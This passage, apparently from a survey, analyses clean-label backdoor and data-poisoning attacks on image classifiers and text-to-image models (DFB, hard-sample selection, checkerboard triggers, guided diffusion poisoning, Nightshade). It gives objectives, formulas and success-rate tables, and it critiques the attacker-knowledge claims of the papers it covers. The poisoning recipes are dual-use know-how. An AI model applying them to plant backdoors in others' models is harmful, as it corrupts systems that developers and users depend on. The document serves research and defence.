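The attacker starts with a public dataset that includes the target class and reduces its labels to two, such as "frog" and "other". One network, the decoder, learns to tell the two apart. A second network, the encoder, receives a picture of a frog and produces a faint pattern. The attacker trains the encoder until the decoder classifies the frog with the pattern added as "other":

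$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{x\in\text{public frogs}}\mathcal{L}\big(g(x+E_\phi(x)),\,\text{other}\big),$$

where $g$ is the decoder and $E_\phi$ the encoder. When the attacker adds such a pattern to a correctly labelled frog in the training set, the victim's model can no longer rely as much on the frog itself and has more reason to learn the pattern.

Ma and colleagues tested this effect on a clean CIFAR-10 classifier. The DFB trigger raised the classifier's average loss on frogs from 0.0009 to 0.84, while the BadNets patch raised it only to 0.05. The DFB increase corresponds to a drop in confidence from 99.9% to about 43%. By the $1-p$ rule, the trigger would gain weight hundreds of times as fast at 43% confidence as at 99.9%.

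The attacker can choose the trigger in two ways. In the fixed version, the attacker runs the encoder on the public frog pictures and keeps the one pattern that changes the decoder's output most. In the other version, the encoder makes a separate pattern for each picture the attacker poisons. The table shows the success rates in per cent.

| Victim's dataset | Public dataset | Poisoned images | BadNets, false labels | BadNets, correct labels | DFB, fixed | DFB, separate patterns |
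|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | 50 | 93.7 | 0.4 | 98.8 | 97.6 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 25 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 77.8 | 76.8 |
| TSRD traffic signs | German traffic signs | 20 | 41.3 | 1.9 | 73.4 | 70.8 |

DFB needs pictures of the target class from outside the training data, because its encoder can't learn to hide frogs, for example, without pictures of frogs. A description of the task isn't enough, so the attack is on the fourth rung of the ladder of attacker knowledge. Ma and colleagues say that it needs no access to any training data and that the public and training datasets have no classes in common. But the targets they list are "tree frog" for the attack on CIFAR-10, "frog" for the attack on Tiny-ImageNet and "limit 30" for the traffic signs. CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet both contain frogs, and the German collection includes the 30 km/h sign.

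Those pictures also have to be related to the victim's. Triggers made from Tiny-ImageNet had no significant effect when Ma and colleagues inserted them into the traffic-sign data.

The algorithm for separate patterns takes training images as input, which contradicts the claim more directly. The fixed version lets an attacker make the trigger without the victim's images, and it did slightly better on all three datasets. But both versions need base samples, and the paper describes inserting the trigger into the victim's training set. An outsider would have to contribute frog pictures from elsewhere, and these experiments do not show how well that would work.

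Ma and colleagues did not compare DFB with Narcissus, and DFB is not among the nine earlier attacks that Yang and colleagues reran. Results for Narcissus vary so much between research groups that a 98.8% success rate from a single paper deserves caution.

### Choosing which pictures to poison

While Narcissus and DFB change the trigger, Nguyen and colleagues keep simple triggers and choose more carefully which images to poison. Their attacker supplies all the images of one class and has no data from the others, as might happen when each region contributes photographs of a local plant species. The model relies more on the trigger when a picture is hard to classify, so the attacker should poison the pictures that look least like the rest of their class.

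Measuring difficulty normally requires a surrogate trained on every class. Nguyen and colleagues instead pass the pictures through a public pretrained network, which turns each one into a vector $z$, and compute

$$s(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(1-\frac{z^\top z_i}{\|z\|\,\|z_i\|}\right),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_k$ are the vectors of the $k$ most similar pictures in the target class. They set $k$ to 50 in the main tests. The attacker poisons the pictures with the highest scores. In a second method, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target class together with a public dataset, keeping the public classes separate or merging them into one, and picks the target-class pictures with the highest loss.

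The table shows success rates in per cent for a ResNet-18 when the attacker poisons 10% of the target class. That is 500 images in CIFAR-10 and 150 in GTSRB, the German traffic-sign collection.

| Choice of images | CIFAR-10, BadNets | CIFAR-10, SIG | GTSRB, BadNets | GTSRB, SIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 45.0 | 60.5 | 5.8 | 48.1 |
| Pretrained network, trained without labels | 91.7 | 80.6 | 10.9 | 57.1 |
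| Pretrained network, trained with labels | 92.1 | 85.4 | 8.5 | 56.1 |
| Surrogate, public classes kept separate | 81.3 | 80.8 | 5.8 | 47.6 |
| Surrogate, public classes merged | 80.8 | 79.1 | 6.2 | 51.7 |

The labelled pretrained network was trained on ImageNet, and the surrogates on Tiny-ImageNet. Both datasets contain many of the same kinds of objects as CIFAR-10, where the choice of images helped a great deal. For traffic signs, which look very different, the pretrained networks still helped a little, but the surrogates often made almost no difference. So public data can replace the victim's other classes for this purpose, but the benefit depends on how closely the public data matches the task.

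Selection also helps an attacker who holds only part of the target class. When the attacker had a fifth of the target class in CIFAR-10, SIG succeeded 68.9% of the time with selection and 45.3% without it. When the attacker had the whole class, the success rates were 76.4% and 50.3%.

The method can also be combined with Narcissus. When Nguyen and colleagues chose the 25 hardest images instead of random ones, the success rate of Narcissus rose from 56.2% to 89.7%. With the easiest images it fell to 13.1%. Because the trigger was the same, this drop suggests that its effect at test time depends on which poisoned images the victim trained on.

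Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, refined the selection of images to poison but went back to using the full training set. They record how often a model misclassifies each image during training and which wrong classes it predicts. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, this raised the success rate of clean-label BadNets from 37.2% to 82.1%. Nguyen and colleagues got a similar improvement with the same number of images and no data from the other classes. The two papers use different patches and training procedures, but access to the full training set does not appear to give a large advantage here. Kirci and Gursoy (2025) applied the same idea to text in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*.

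Careful selection may also make the poison harder to remove. In tests in *SAGE*, the cleaning method reduced the success rate of Narcissus to 13.1%, but three attacks with Wicked Oddities selection still succeeded 27–46% of the time. Each attack poisoned 10% of the target class. Another defence, FLARE, suppressed those three attacks further, but left the model only about 46–55% accurate on clean images.

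### A trigger computed without images

The proof in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* suggests another way to avoid using data. The attacker draws a random direction and places one poisoned example far along it. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every training example, so the clean data offer little resistance. For a linear classifier, the proof requires the poisoned example to have a size $r$ of more than

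$$\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ their maximum size, $C$ the weight that training gives to errors, and $\tau$ a bound on the cosine between the poison and any clean example.

For 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size, $\tau$ is about 0.09. With $R=C=1$, the poison would have to be about 4,500 times as large as the largest clean example, which is impossible for an ordinary image. If the clean data are always zero along the chosen direction, the requirement drops to $r>1/\sqrt C$, which is $r>1$ in this example. The paper's experiments succeeded with much smaller poison than the proof requires, but the paper does not study whether a victim would detect that poison.

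Yang and colleagues use a general property of photographs to derive a direction that natural images hardly use. They look for the pattern $\delta$ that stands out most from natural variation, which they measure by

$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the trigger and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of natural images. The score is high if images vary little in the direction of $\delta$. The attacker does not know $\Sigma$, so Yang and colleagues assume only that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. For a pattern that is the same in all three colour channels, with values $g_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, the problem becomes to maximise

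$$\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2,$$

where the first sum runs over neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. Each squared difference is at most 4, when one pixel has the value 1 and its neighbour $-1$. A checkerboard of single pixels achieves this for every pair at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are.

With a pixel limit of 10, the checkerboard trigger succeeded 95.7% of the time using 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images and 74.4% using one. Yang and colleagues also computed a trigger from the covariance of all 50,000 training images, again with the same pattern in each colour channel, and it succeeded 93.5% of the time. Having the complete training set therefore didn't help the attacker design a better trigger, although errors in the estimated covariance may have weakened the one computed from it.

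A victim who expects the trigger can easily remove it. Strong blurring reduced its success rate on CIFAR-10 to almost zero. A coarser checkerboard with blocks of 2 by 2 pixels brought the rate back up to 51–71%, but needed 100 poisoned images instead of 20.

Even this attacker needs images to carry the trigger. Yang and colleagues assume the attacker can access all the victim's images of the target class and replace some with poisoned versions. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, poisoning 520 images, or 40% of the class, gave a success rate of 83.8%. With 460 images, the rate was only 59.2%. An outsider who could add images but not replace the victim's would have to find hundreds of suitable ones, and all the clean images of the class would remain.

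## Generative models trained on the victim's distribution

An attacker who can't find hundreds of suitable pictures could try to generate them. Poisoning attacks have used generative models since 2017, and one of these attacks succeeds more often with generated base samples than with real ones. But the generators were trained on the same benchmarks as the victims, so someone had to have the real data first.

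### Early attacks with autoencoders and GANs

*Generative Poisoning Attack Method Against Neural Networks* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2017) uses a generative model to speed up an availability attack. The basic method is slow because it changes one value of the poisoned image at a time and measures how the loss on clean images responds, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. The faster method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder turns a mislabeled training image into poison, and the attacker adjusts the autoencoder using gradients from the victim's model. When the attacker measured the damage on 1,000 clean images, producing one poisoned CIFAR-10 image took 14 seconds instead of 3,448. Both methods lowered the model's accuracy from 71% to about 21%, but the model was learning from one poisoned example at a time, which is much easier to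 exploit than ordinary training on a full dataset.

The attacker in this study has the victim's training set, a validation set and the exact parameters of the victim's model, and the paper names no other source of data for the autoencoder. The generator therefore saves time but doesn't supply any data the attacker lacks. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the basic method did damage much faster when it started from a real image than from random noise. The number of clean images used to measure the damage mattered less, as the autoencoder attack still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 23% with 10 images instead of 1,000.

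Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added a third network to the usual two of a GAN. The generator $G$ produces images for a class that the attacker chooses, and the discriminator $D$ tries to tell them from real images of that class. The third network, a classifier $C$, represents the victim's model and trains on a mixture of real and generated images. The three networks compete over

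$$\min_G\ \max_{D,\,C}\ \ \alpha\,V(D,G)+(1-\alpha)\,W(C,G),$$

where $V$ is high when the discriminator succeeds and $W$ is the classifier's training loss with the sign reversed. The attacker sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A high value favours realistic images, and a low value favours harmful ones.

Both the discriminator and the classifier need real images throughout training. Muñoz-González and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's training data, which they call unrealistic in most practical cases. In a test on a classifier that separates 3s from 5s, their attack with $\alpha=0.1$ raised the error from 2.5% to more than 12%, but this took generated 5s equal to 40% of the training set. A more specific attack, tested on all ten digits, needed only 4% poison to raise the share of 3s classified as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%.

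At $\alpha=1$ the classifier has no influence on the generator, and the method becomes an ordinary GAN whose samples imitate real data. Muñoz-González and colleagues tried this setting only on artificial two-dimensional points. With images they went no higher than 0.9, and the attack weakened as $\alpha$ increased, as expected, since realistic images with correct labels are not harmful in themselves. These experiments do not show how well such images would work as base samples for another attack.

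They also found that an outlier detector rejected a smaller share of the generated digits than of the real ones whenever $\alpha$ was at least 0.1. They attribute this to the generator, which poorly covers the sparsely populated parts of the distribution. This helps the attacker avoid detection, but the same kind of error would ruin an attack that depends on a rare type of example.

In *DeepPoison*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use a GAN to add faint features of one class to real images of another. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they first train a feature extractor on the complete dataset. For two face datasets, they instead use FaceNet, an existing face-recognition network, but the images they poison still come from those datasets.

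The GAN in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* comes closer to producing base samples. The attacker takes a real image of the target class and one of another class, and searches for the inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$ from which the GAN $G$ most nearly reproduces them. The poisoned image is

$$x=G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1+\tau\,z_2\big)$$

with the trigger added. At $\tau=0.2$, the image still looks like the target class but is harder to classify, as a clean-label trigger requires. The GAN learned from CIFAR-10 itself, usually from only the two classes in question.

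GAN interpolation was less effective than adversarial perturbations of real images. One likely reason is that the GAN's images were blurry and had no strong features of any class. A model can fit such images by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the label, which fails when the trigger appears on a clear photograph. In a separate test, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it ineffective. Base samples from a poor generator could have the same problem.

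The paper also considers an attacker without a generator, who blends the pixels of a real training image with those of a CINIC-10 image. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and consists mostly of downsized ImageNet images. The blended images worked less well than the GAN's but better than correctly labelled images with only a trigger added. The standard release of CINIC-10 also contains all of CIFAR-10, so unless the experimenters removed those images, this was only partly a test of data from another source.

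### How guided diffusion poisoning works

These attacks all alter or combine real images. Guided Diffusion Poisoning (Souri et al., 2024) instead uses a diffusion model to create the base samples from scratch. It builds on Sleeper Agent, the earlier backdoor attack that selects the real images with the largest training gradients. The diffusion model can produce new images that suit the attack better than existing ones.

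The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker generates many images of one class with a diffusion model, and steers each one slightly towards effective poison.
2. An ordinary attack then perturbs these images by a limited amount, usually up to 16 out of 255 per pixel value. For targeted poisoning this is Witches' Brew, the gradient-matching attack of Geiping and colleagues. For backdoors it is Sleeper Agent.
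3. The attacker keeps the images with the lowest poisoning loss and swaps them for random training images of the same class.

The steering in step 1 happens while the diffusion model removes noise. At each step the model has a noisy image $x_t$ and makes an estimate $e_t$ of the noise in it. Subtracting the estimated noise gives a preview of the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0=\big(x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;e_t\big)\big/\sqrt{\alpha_t}.$$

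Here $\alpha_t$ sets the proportion of image to noise at step $t$, and has nothing to do with the $\alpha$ of the three-part GAN. The attacker then replaces the noise estimate with

$$e_t'=e_t+s(t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\ell\big(c,\,f(\hat x_0)\big).$$

The function $f$ is an ordinary network that takes the preview as input, $c$ is the output the attacker wants from it, and the loss $\ell$ measures how far the actual output is from $c$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t}\ell$ is the direction in which changing the noisy image would increase this loss fastest. The number $s(t)$ sets the strength of the guidance. Because the attacker adds the gradient to the estimated noise, the model removes it along with the noise, and the image moves towards a lower loss.

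Suppose one pixel of the noisy image has the value 1, the noise estimate is 0.5 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The pixel's preview is $(1-0.6\times0.5)/0.8=0.875$. If the loss increases with the pixel's value, a guidance term of 0.1 raises the noise estimate to 0.6 and lowers the preview to 0.8. The model then adds back slightly less noise than before and repeats the process until a clean picture remains.

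The attacker uses two losses. A classifier loss is low when a pretrained classifier recognises the picture as the intended class, such as "bird", so it keeps the label correct. The other loss is a version of gradient matching,

$$1-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\big(g_i,\,g_{\text{adv}}\big),$$

where $g_i$ is the training gradient of the $i$-th generated image and $g_{\text{adv}}$ the gradient of the adversarial loss. The original version compares $g_{\text{adv}}$ with the sum of the poison's gradients, so single images can point in quite different directions. Souri and colleagues match each image separately because this improved the quality of the pictures.

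The poisoning loss guides generation only very weakly. Geiping and colleagues found that if the attacker could change a single poisoned image without limit, the best match for the adversarial gradient would be the target image itself with the wrong label. This suggests that strong guidance would tend to turn a generated bird into a copy of the target, such as a truck, and a person would notice the wrong label. With weak guidance, the pictures remain birds but take on some of the target's colours.

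### Results against real base samples

The table shows attack success rates (%) against a ResNet-18 that the victim trains from scratch, with a pixel limit of 16. For the real base samples, the targeted attacks (Witches' Brew) use random images and the backdoor attacks (Sleeper Agent) use images with large training gradients.

| Attack and dataset | Poisoned images | Real base samples | Generated base samples |
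|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 | 30 |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 13.44 | 35.28 |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 29.11 | 47.71 |
| Backdoor, ImageNet | 100 | 3.50 | 14.00 |

One hundred images are about 0.008% of ImageNet. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each figure averages only ten random combinations of classes or targets, so the difference between 20% and 70% is about five cases. But the generated base samples did better in every comparison the paper reports, including those with three older attacks. Using 200 generated images raised the success of Bullseye Polytope, a refinement of the convex polytope attack, from 20% to 60%.

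In the original Sleeper Agent tests on CIFAR-10, Souri and colleagues measured a success rate of 49.8% with 100 carefully chosen real images, about the same as the backdoor result with 50 generated images. The comparison is rough because the success rate with 50 real images was 24.7% in the original tests but 29.1% in the later paper.

The attack still depends heavily on the pixel changes in step 2. When Souri and colleagues lowered the limit on these changes from 16 to 8, the success rate of the targeted attack with 50 generated images fell from 70% to 10%. With real images, the attack never succeeded at the lower limit. The diffusion model seems to provide better starting images that still need pixel changes to work as poison, although the paper does not test the generated images unchanged.

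Poison made with a ResNet-18 surrogate also worked on other networks, but the advantage of generated images over real base samples varied. With 50 images, the backdoor's success rate on the closely related ResNet-34 was 39.6% for generated images and 15.7% for real ones. On VGG11, which has a very different design, the rates were 12.6% and 11.2%. In the targeted attack with 100 images, the rates were 52.5% and 35% on ResNet-34, and 13.75% and zero on MobileNet-V2. These tests change the victim's architecture but not the attacker's access to data.

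Souri and colleagues tried seven defences against their attacks, with mixed results, though they conclude that the attacks bypass all seven. Spectral Signatures, which removes training examples whose internal representations are unusual, cut the backdoor's success rate from 47.7% to 16.2% and lowered the model's accuracy by only two points. Most of the other defences left the success rate between 24% and 39%, and Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, had no effect. Each of the three defences they tested on the targeted attack still let it succeed 40–50% of the time. The researchers tuned the defences to preserve the model's accuracy, so stricter settings might have stopped more poison.

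It's not clear whether generated images are easier to filter out than real ones. Spectral Signatures reduced the generated backdoor's success by about 66% and Sleeper Agent's by about 56% in Sleeper Agent's original tests, but Sleeper Agent used ten times as many poisoned images. None of the seven defences was designed to recognise AI-generated images.

To check the labels, Souri and colleagues asked annotators to sort a mix of 500 generated base samples and 500 real CIFAR-10 images into the ten classes, without telling them which were generated. The annotators chose the intended class for 96.8% of the generated images and 93% of the real ones. The difference may be due to the classifier loss, which favours images that are easy to recognise. The annotators saw the images before the pixel changes of step 2, so the test confirms the labels of the base samples but not those of the final poison.

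### Whose data the generator learned from

These results show that generated base samples can work better than real ones, which matters for an attacker who can insert only a few images. But the attacker in the paper already has the training set, so the results don't show that an attacker can succeed without the victim's data. Souri and colleagues list the diffusion model's need for all or a large part of that set as a limitation. They suggest that a general text-to-image model might remove this requirement, but leave this to future work.

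The diffusion models were downloaded already trained. The CIFAR-10 model came from Ho and colleagues and the ImageNet model from Dhariwal and Nichol, and each had learned from the benchmark the victim used. An attacker could also download these models for free, but only because the datasets are public and other researchers had already trained on them.

The generator also replaces real data in only one of its four uses, as base samples. The surrogate is still trained on the real training set, and the backdoor attack still uses real images to retrain the surrogate and to estimate the adversarial loss. An outsider with perfect base samples therefore still couldn't run the attack as described.

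*CBV* (2026), a later attack on models that process both images and text, uses a diffusion model but still needs base samples. The attacker adds noise to a clean image, then removes the noise while guiding the result towards the features of an image with the trigger. Each poisoned image stays close to the clean image it started from.

Some evidence suggests that a surrogate can do without much of a very large training set. On ImageNet, Geiping and colleagues trained the surrogate for Witches' Brew on a random half of the data and the victim's model on another random half, which included the poison. The attack succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 100% when only the victim's data were reduced. When both models used 30% of the data, the attack succeeded 60% of the time, the same as when only the victim's data were reduced to 30%. Each figure comes from only five runs. Also, 30% of ImageNet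 is still several hundred thousand images, so these results do not show that a small sample would be enough.

### What a generator can add to the attacker's own samples

The earlier point that a generator adds no information if it learns only from the attacker's own real samples follows from a basic theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let $S$ be those samples and $P$ the training distribution. The generated images $\tilde X$ depend on $P$ only through $S$, and so

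$$I(P;\tilde X)\ \le\ I(P;S),$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This holds however many images the attacker draws.

The limit is easy to see when the attacker only needs an average, as in gradient cancelling. As before, the mean of 100 real samples with a standard deviation of 1 is typically off by 0.1. If a generator reproduces the mean and spread of those 100 samples perfectly, the mean of $m$ generated samples is typically off by

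$$\sqrt{\frac1{100}+\frac1m}.$$

With 100 generated samples, the error is 0.14, which is worse than using the real samples directly. With a million, the error is 0.1, which is still no better than using the real samples.

A generator can still improve on its training data if it has correct assumptions built in. Suppose the data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker wants to know how often a value exceeds 3. The true rate is about 1 in 740, but 87% of samples of size 100 contain no such value, so counting would give an estimate of zero. A generator built on a bell curve and fitted to the same 100 values typically gets the rate right to within a factor of about two. The improvement comes from the assumption, so the generator would produce values above 3 even if the real data had none. Image generators also have built-in assumptions, such as that an object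 can appear anywhere in the picture, but nobody can list them all or check whether each one holds for the victim's data.

The inequality also doesn't rule out a better attack. Guided diffusion poisoning succeeds partly because the attacker can search among images outside the dataset, which may help even an attacker who knows little about the distribution. An attacker with 1,000 photographs of birds might generate bird images whose gradients match the attack better than those of any of the photographs. But the match is only as good as the surrogate model used to compute the gradients, and bird photographs alone are not enough to train one.

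If someone else trained the generator, the limit depends instead on how much data that person had. In the example of the mean, a generator trained by a third party on 50,000 samples could reduce the attacker's error from 0.1 to about 0.004, not counting the generator's own errors. If a hospital kept its scans private but published a generator trained on them, outsiders would have something close to a sampling oracle. They might also train a surrogate on its output, provided that it supplied reliable labels. Keeping the training set secret therefore offers less protection once a good generator of the same data is public.

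### The missing comparison

Guided diffusion poisoning differs from its baselines in several ways, and the experiments can't separate their effects. Its base samples are synthetic, the attacker has steered them towards the goal, and step 3 discards the least promising ones. Witches' Brew keeps the random real images it starts with. Sleeper Agent selects its images, but before perturbing them rather than after.

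Real images gave 20% success on CIFAR-10, and the full method gave 70%. Replacing real images with unguided synthetic ones might lower success by 10 percentage points, and guidance and filtering might then add 60. Or unguided images might work as well as real ones, and guidance and filtering might add 50. The first case would be worse for an attacker who has a generator but no good surrogate to guide it. In the second, generated images could fully replace real base samples.

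To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to run the same attack with real and with unguided generated base samples, pairing each with a surrogate trained on real data and one trained on unguided generated data. The table shows which of these combinations the gradient-matching attacks discussed here cover.

| Base samples | Surrogate trained on real data | Surrogate trained on generated data |
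|---|---|---|
| Real | Witches' Brew, Sleeper Agent | not tested |
| Generated without guidance | not tested | not tested |
| Generated with guidance | Guided diffusion poisoning | not tested |

The number of poisoned images, the pixel limit and the filtering would have to be the same in every cell, so the attacker with real images should also be able to perturb many of them and keep the best. The cell in which both the base samples and the surrogate come from an unguided generator is the closest to an attacker with no real data. The experiment should also vary the generator's training data, using the victim's own training set, separate samples from the same distribution, and only a few hundred of those separate samples.

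## General-purpose image generators as the source of samples

An attacker with a public text-to-image model needs only the names of the victim's classes to generate a labelled dataset. In 2024, Souri and colleagues suggested that such a model might replace the generators used in guided diffusion poisoning, which were trained on the victim's own benchmarks. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of that suggestion, or any targeted or clean-label attack on a classifier that starts from class names alone. The evidence therefore comes from work that uses only part of the idea.

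### Backdoors carried by generated pictures

The closest attempt, the slightly older *Synthesizing Physical Backdoor Datasets* (Yang, La and colleagues, 2023), studies backdoors whose trigger is a real object, such as a tennis ball or a book. An attacker can set off such a backdoor by placing the object in front of a camera, but first needs many pictures that contain it, 65,000 to poison 5% of ImageNet. In the "label-only access" case, the attacker has the class names but no images. The attacker chooses an object, uses the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of a class together with that object, and keeps those that an automatic scorer rates as most natural.

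Yang and colleagues report high success on real photographs for their framework, which also covers attackers who edit pictures from an existing dataset. But the label-only attacker has an unusual advantage over someone who slips 50 pictures into an existing collection and has to match images they have never seen. The label-only attacker publishes the whole dataset as bait, perhaps in a medical field where real data are scarce, and waits for someone to train on it. The victim's training distribution is then whatever the generator produces, so the poison matches it automatically. The remaining mismatch is between the generated training pictures and the real scenes the model is later used on.

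Such an outsider would also find it harder to choose the object. Yang and colleagues recommend one that fits the scene but appears with the subject less than half the time, because a very common object would set off the backdoor constantly. Their framework estimates how often the two appear together by running a visual question-answering model on images from the dataset. An attacker who has only the class names can't tell how many of the victim's dog images already include a tennis ball.

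In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) test attacks that poison generated images. The victim has a small set of real images, which Stable Diffusion expands with four variations of each. The attacker adds the trigger only to some of the generated images, so that poisoned images make up 20% of the target class. Xiang and colleagues ran six existing attacks this way, and again with the trigger on real images and no expansion.

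Only two of the six attacks had even modest success with real images. Averaged over six datasets, the success rate of Narcissus fell from 25.3% with real images to 18.4% with generated ones. The rate for COMBAT, which trains a network to produce the trigger, fell from 22.7% to 7.9%. The other four attacks stayed below 8% with either kind of image. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of using generated images, because the victim models in that condition also trained on five times as much data. Results also varied widely between datasets. Narcissus did slightly better with generated faces than with real ones (75.2% against 73.2%), but its success rate fell from 19.5% to 0.3% on Caltech-101, a collection of images of everyday objects.

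Xiang and colleagues attribute the drop in attack success to a clean model's higher confidence on generated images, which it recognises more easily even after the attacker adds the trigger. On ten ImageNet classes, the model's average confidence in the correct label was 0.33 for real images with a trigger and 0.45 for generated ones. By the $1-p$ rule described earlier, the trigger should then gain weight about 18% more slowly. That is a modest slowdown, but COMBAT's success on the same dataset fell from 40.9% to 14.9%. On a dataset of pets, confidence barely changed (0.29 to 0.30), yet COMBAT's success still fell from 18.1% to 4.4%. Confidence can therefore explain only part of the drop.

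Their own attack puts the trigger into the generation process. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed representation $z$ of the picture, and the attacker changes it partway through to

$$z'=(1+w)\,z+b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the same for every poisoned picture. The attacker fits them so that a surrogate assigns the resulting pictures to the target class, and the generator then finishes each picture as usual. This succeeded 71.7% of the time on average. The attacker is not short of data, however. Every poisoned picture starts from a real training image, and Xiang and colleagues fit the trigger on real images of all classes because generated ones may follow a different distribution.

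These results bear on the comparison missing from guided diffusion poisoning, because the base samples used in the six older attacks were not steered towards the attacker's goal. Those samples did worse than real images on average, which suggests that guidance and filtering explain much of Souri and colleagues' success. The evidence is weak, though, because Sleeper Agent, the attack that both papers use, failed here on both real and generated images, with success rates of 4.2% and 2.4%.

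### Nightshade

Text-to-image models are also targets of poisoning. In *Nightshade*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) attack one concept at a time, for example by making a model produce a cat when asked for a dog. They offer the method to artists and companies who want to deter developers from training on their work without permission. The attacker posts captioned pictures online and hopes that the victim's scraper collects them.

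A crude version of the attack pairs captions about dogs with pictures of cats. Against a model trained from scratch on a million captioned images, the attack succeeded 77% of the time with 500 such pairs and 92% with 1,000, according to a CLIP classifier that labelled the model's output. But a filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures catches most of these pairs.

Nightshade avoids the visible mismatch. The attacker collects real photographs of dogs whose captions are clearly about dogs, and asks an open text-to-image model for "a photo of a cat". The resulting pictures, called anchors, never enter the training set. For each real photograph $x$, the attacker takes an anchor $x^a$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

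$$\big\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\;0\big).$$

$F$ is the part of the open model that turns a picture into features, and LPIPS measures how different two pictures look to a person. The first term makes the dog's features resemble the cat's. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, penalises changes that exceed a visibility limit $p$. This is feature collision with a generated picture in place of the target.

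About 100 poisoned pictures were usually enough. Shan and colleagues tested the small model trained from scratch and three large models that the victim updates with 100,000 new images. The table gives percentage success rates for 200 poisoned pictures, again measured with CLIP.

| Model the attacker uses | Victim: small model | Victim: Stable Diffusion 2 | Victim: Stable Diffusion XL | Victim: DeepFloyd |
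|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 96 | 76 | 72 | 79 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87 | 87 | 78 | 86 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90 | 85 | 91 | 90 |
| DeepFloyd | 87 | 81 | 80 | 90 |

The average is 91% when the attacker and victim use the same model and 83% when they use different ones. The drop is almost zero when the attacker uses Stable Diffusion XL.

This is a favourable case for a public generator. Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd both learned from LAION, an index of captioned web images, and the others learned from similar collections. The attacker's model therefore represents a cat in roughly the same way as the victim's. An attacker targeting a hospital's skin-lesion classifier would lack this advantage, because no public model learned from comparable data. The attacker also needs few poison images here, because only about 2,260 of the million images related to the average concept, and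 Shan and colleagues found that poison equal to about 2% of the related clean images was enough.

Nightshade also uses the generator for only one purpose. Its base samples are real photographs from LAION. The new images used to update the three large victim models also come from LAION, so against those models the attacker has something close to a sampling oracle. The small model is a better test because it was trained on a different collection, Conceptual Captions. Poison made from LAION photographs still succeeded against it at least 87% of the time. Evidently, real images from another source can serve as base samples when both sources are broad collections of web images.

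Shan and colleagues want anchor pictures that are as typical as possible. Real photographs of cats vary in pose and background, so they push the model in partly conflicting directions. Suppose each poisoned picture moves the model by $\mu$ in the useful direction and by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ in others. With $N$ pictures, the useful movement is $N\mu$ and the random part is about $\sigma\sqrt N$, so their ratio is $\sqrt N\,\mu/\sigma$. Halving $\sigma$ then helps as much as using four times as many pictures. A generator whose cats all look alike is therefore useful here, although the same lack of variety would hurt an attacker who wanted to imitate the victim's training set.

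### Prompted data against a finished model

*Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether prompts can produce a substitute training set. It studies attacks on a victim's model that is already running, rather than poisoning. The attacker wants to copy the model (model extraction), find out which examples it was trained on (membership inference), or reconstruct its inputs from its outputs (model inversion). All three attacks usually require data similar to the victim's. Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker knows only what the classes mean and can send the model inputs and read its confidence in each class.

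The attacker builds the dataset in three steps:

1. Prompting. The attacker asks Stable Diffusion XL for realistic pictures of each class, or GPT-4 for texts, and discards any that the victim's model assigns to another class.
2. Augmentation. Generated examples tend to be too clear-cut, so the attacker adds random noise to one in growing amounts until the victim's model changes its answer. The noisy copies collected before that point join the dataset. For CIFAR-10 there were 250 generated pictures per class and 6,000 noisy copies.
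3. Filtering. The attacker computes the victim's average output for each class and measures how far the outputs for examples of every other class lie from it. Any example whose distance is more than three standard deviations from the mean is removed.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of the copied model. The comparison attacker has the victim's training set and knows its model's architecture. In the last column, the attacker labels random pixels or random words with the outputs of the victim's model.

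| Task | Victim's model | Copy from victim's training set | Copy from generated data, augmented | Copy from generated data, not augmented | Copy from random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 95.9 | 60.7 |
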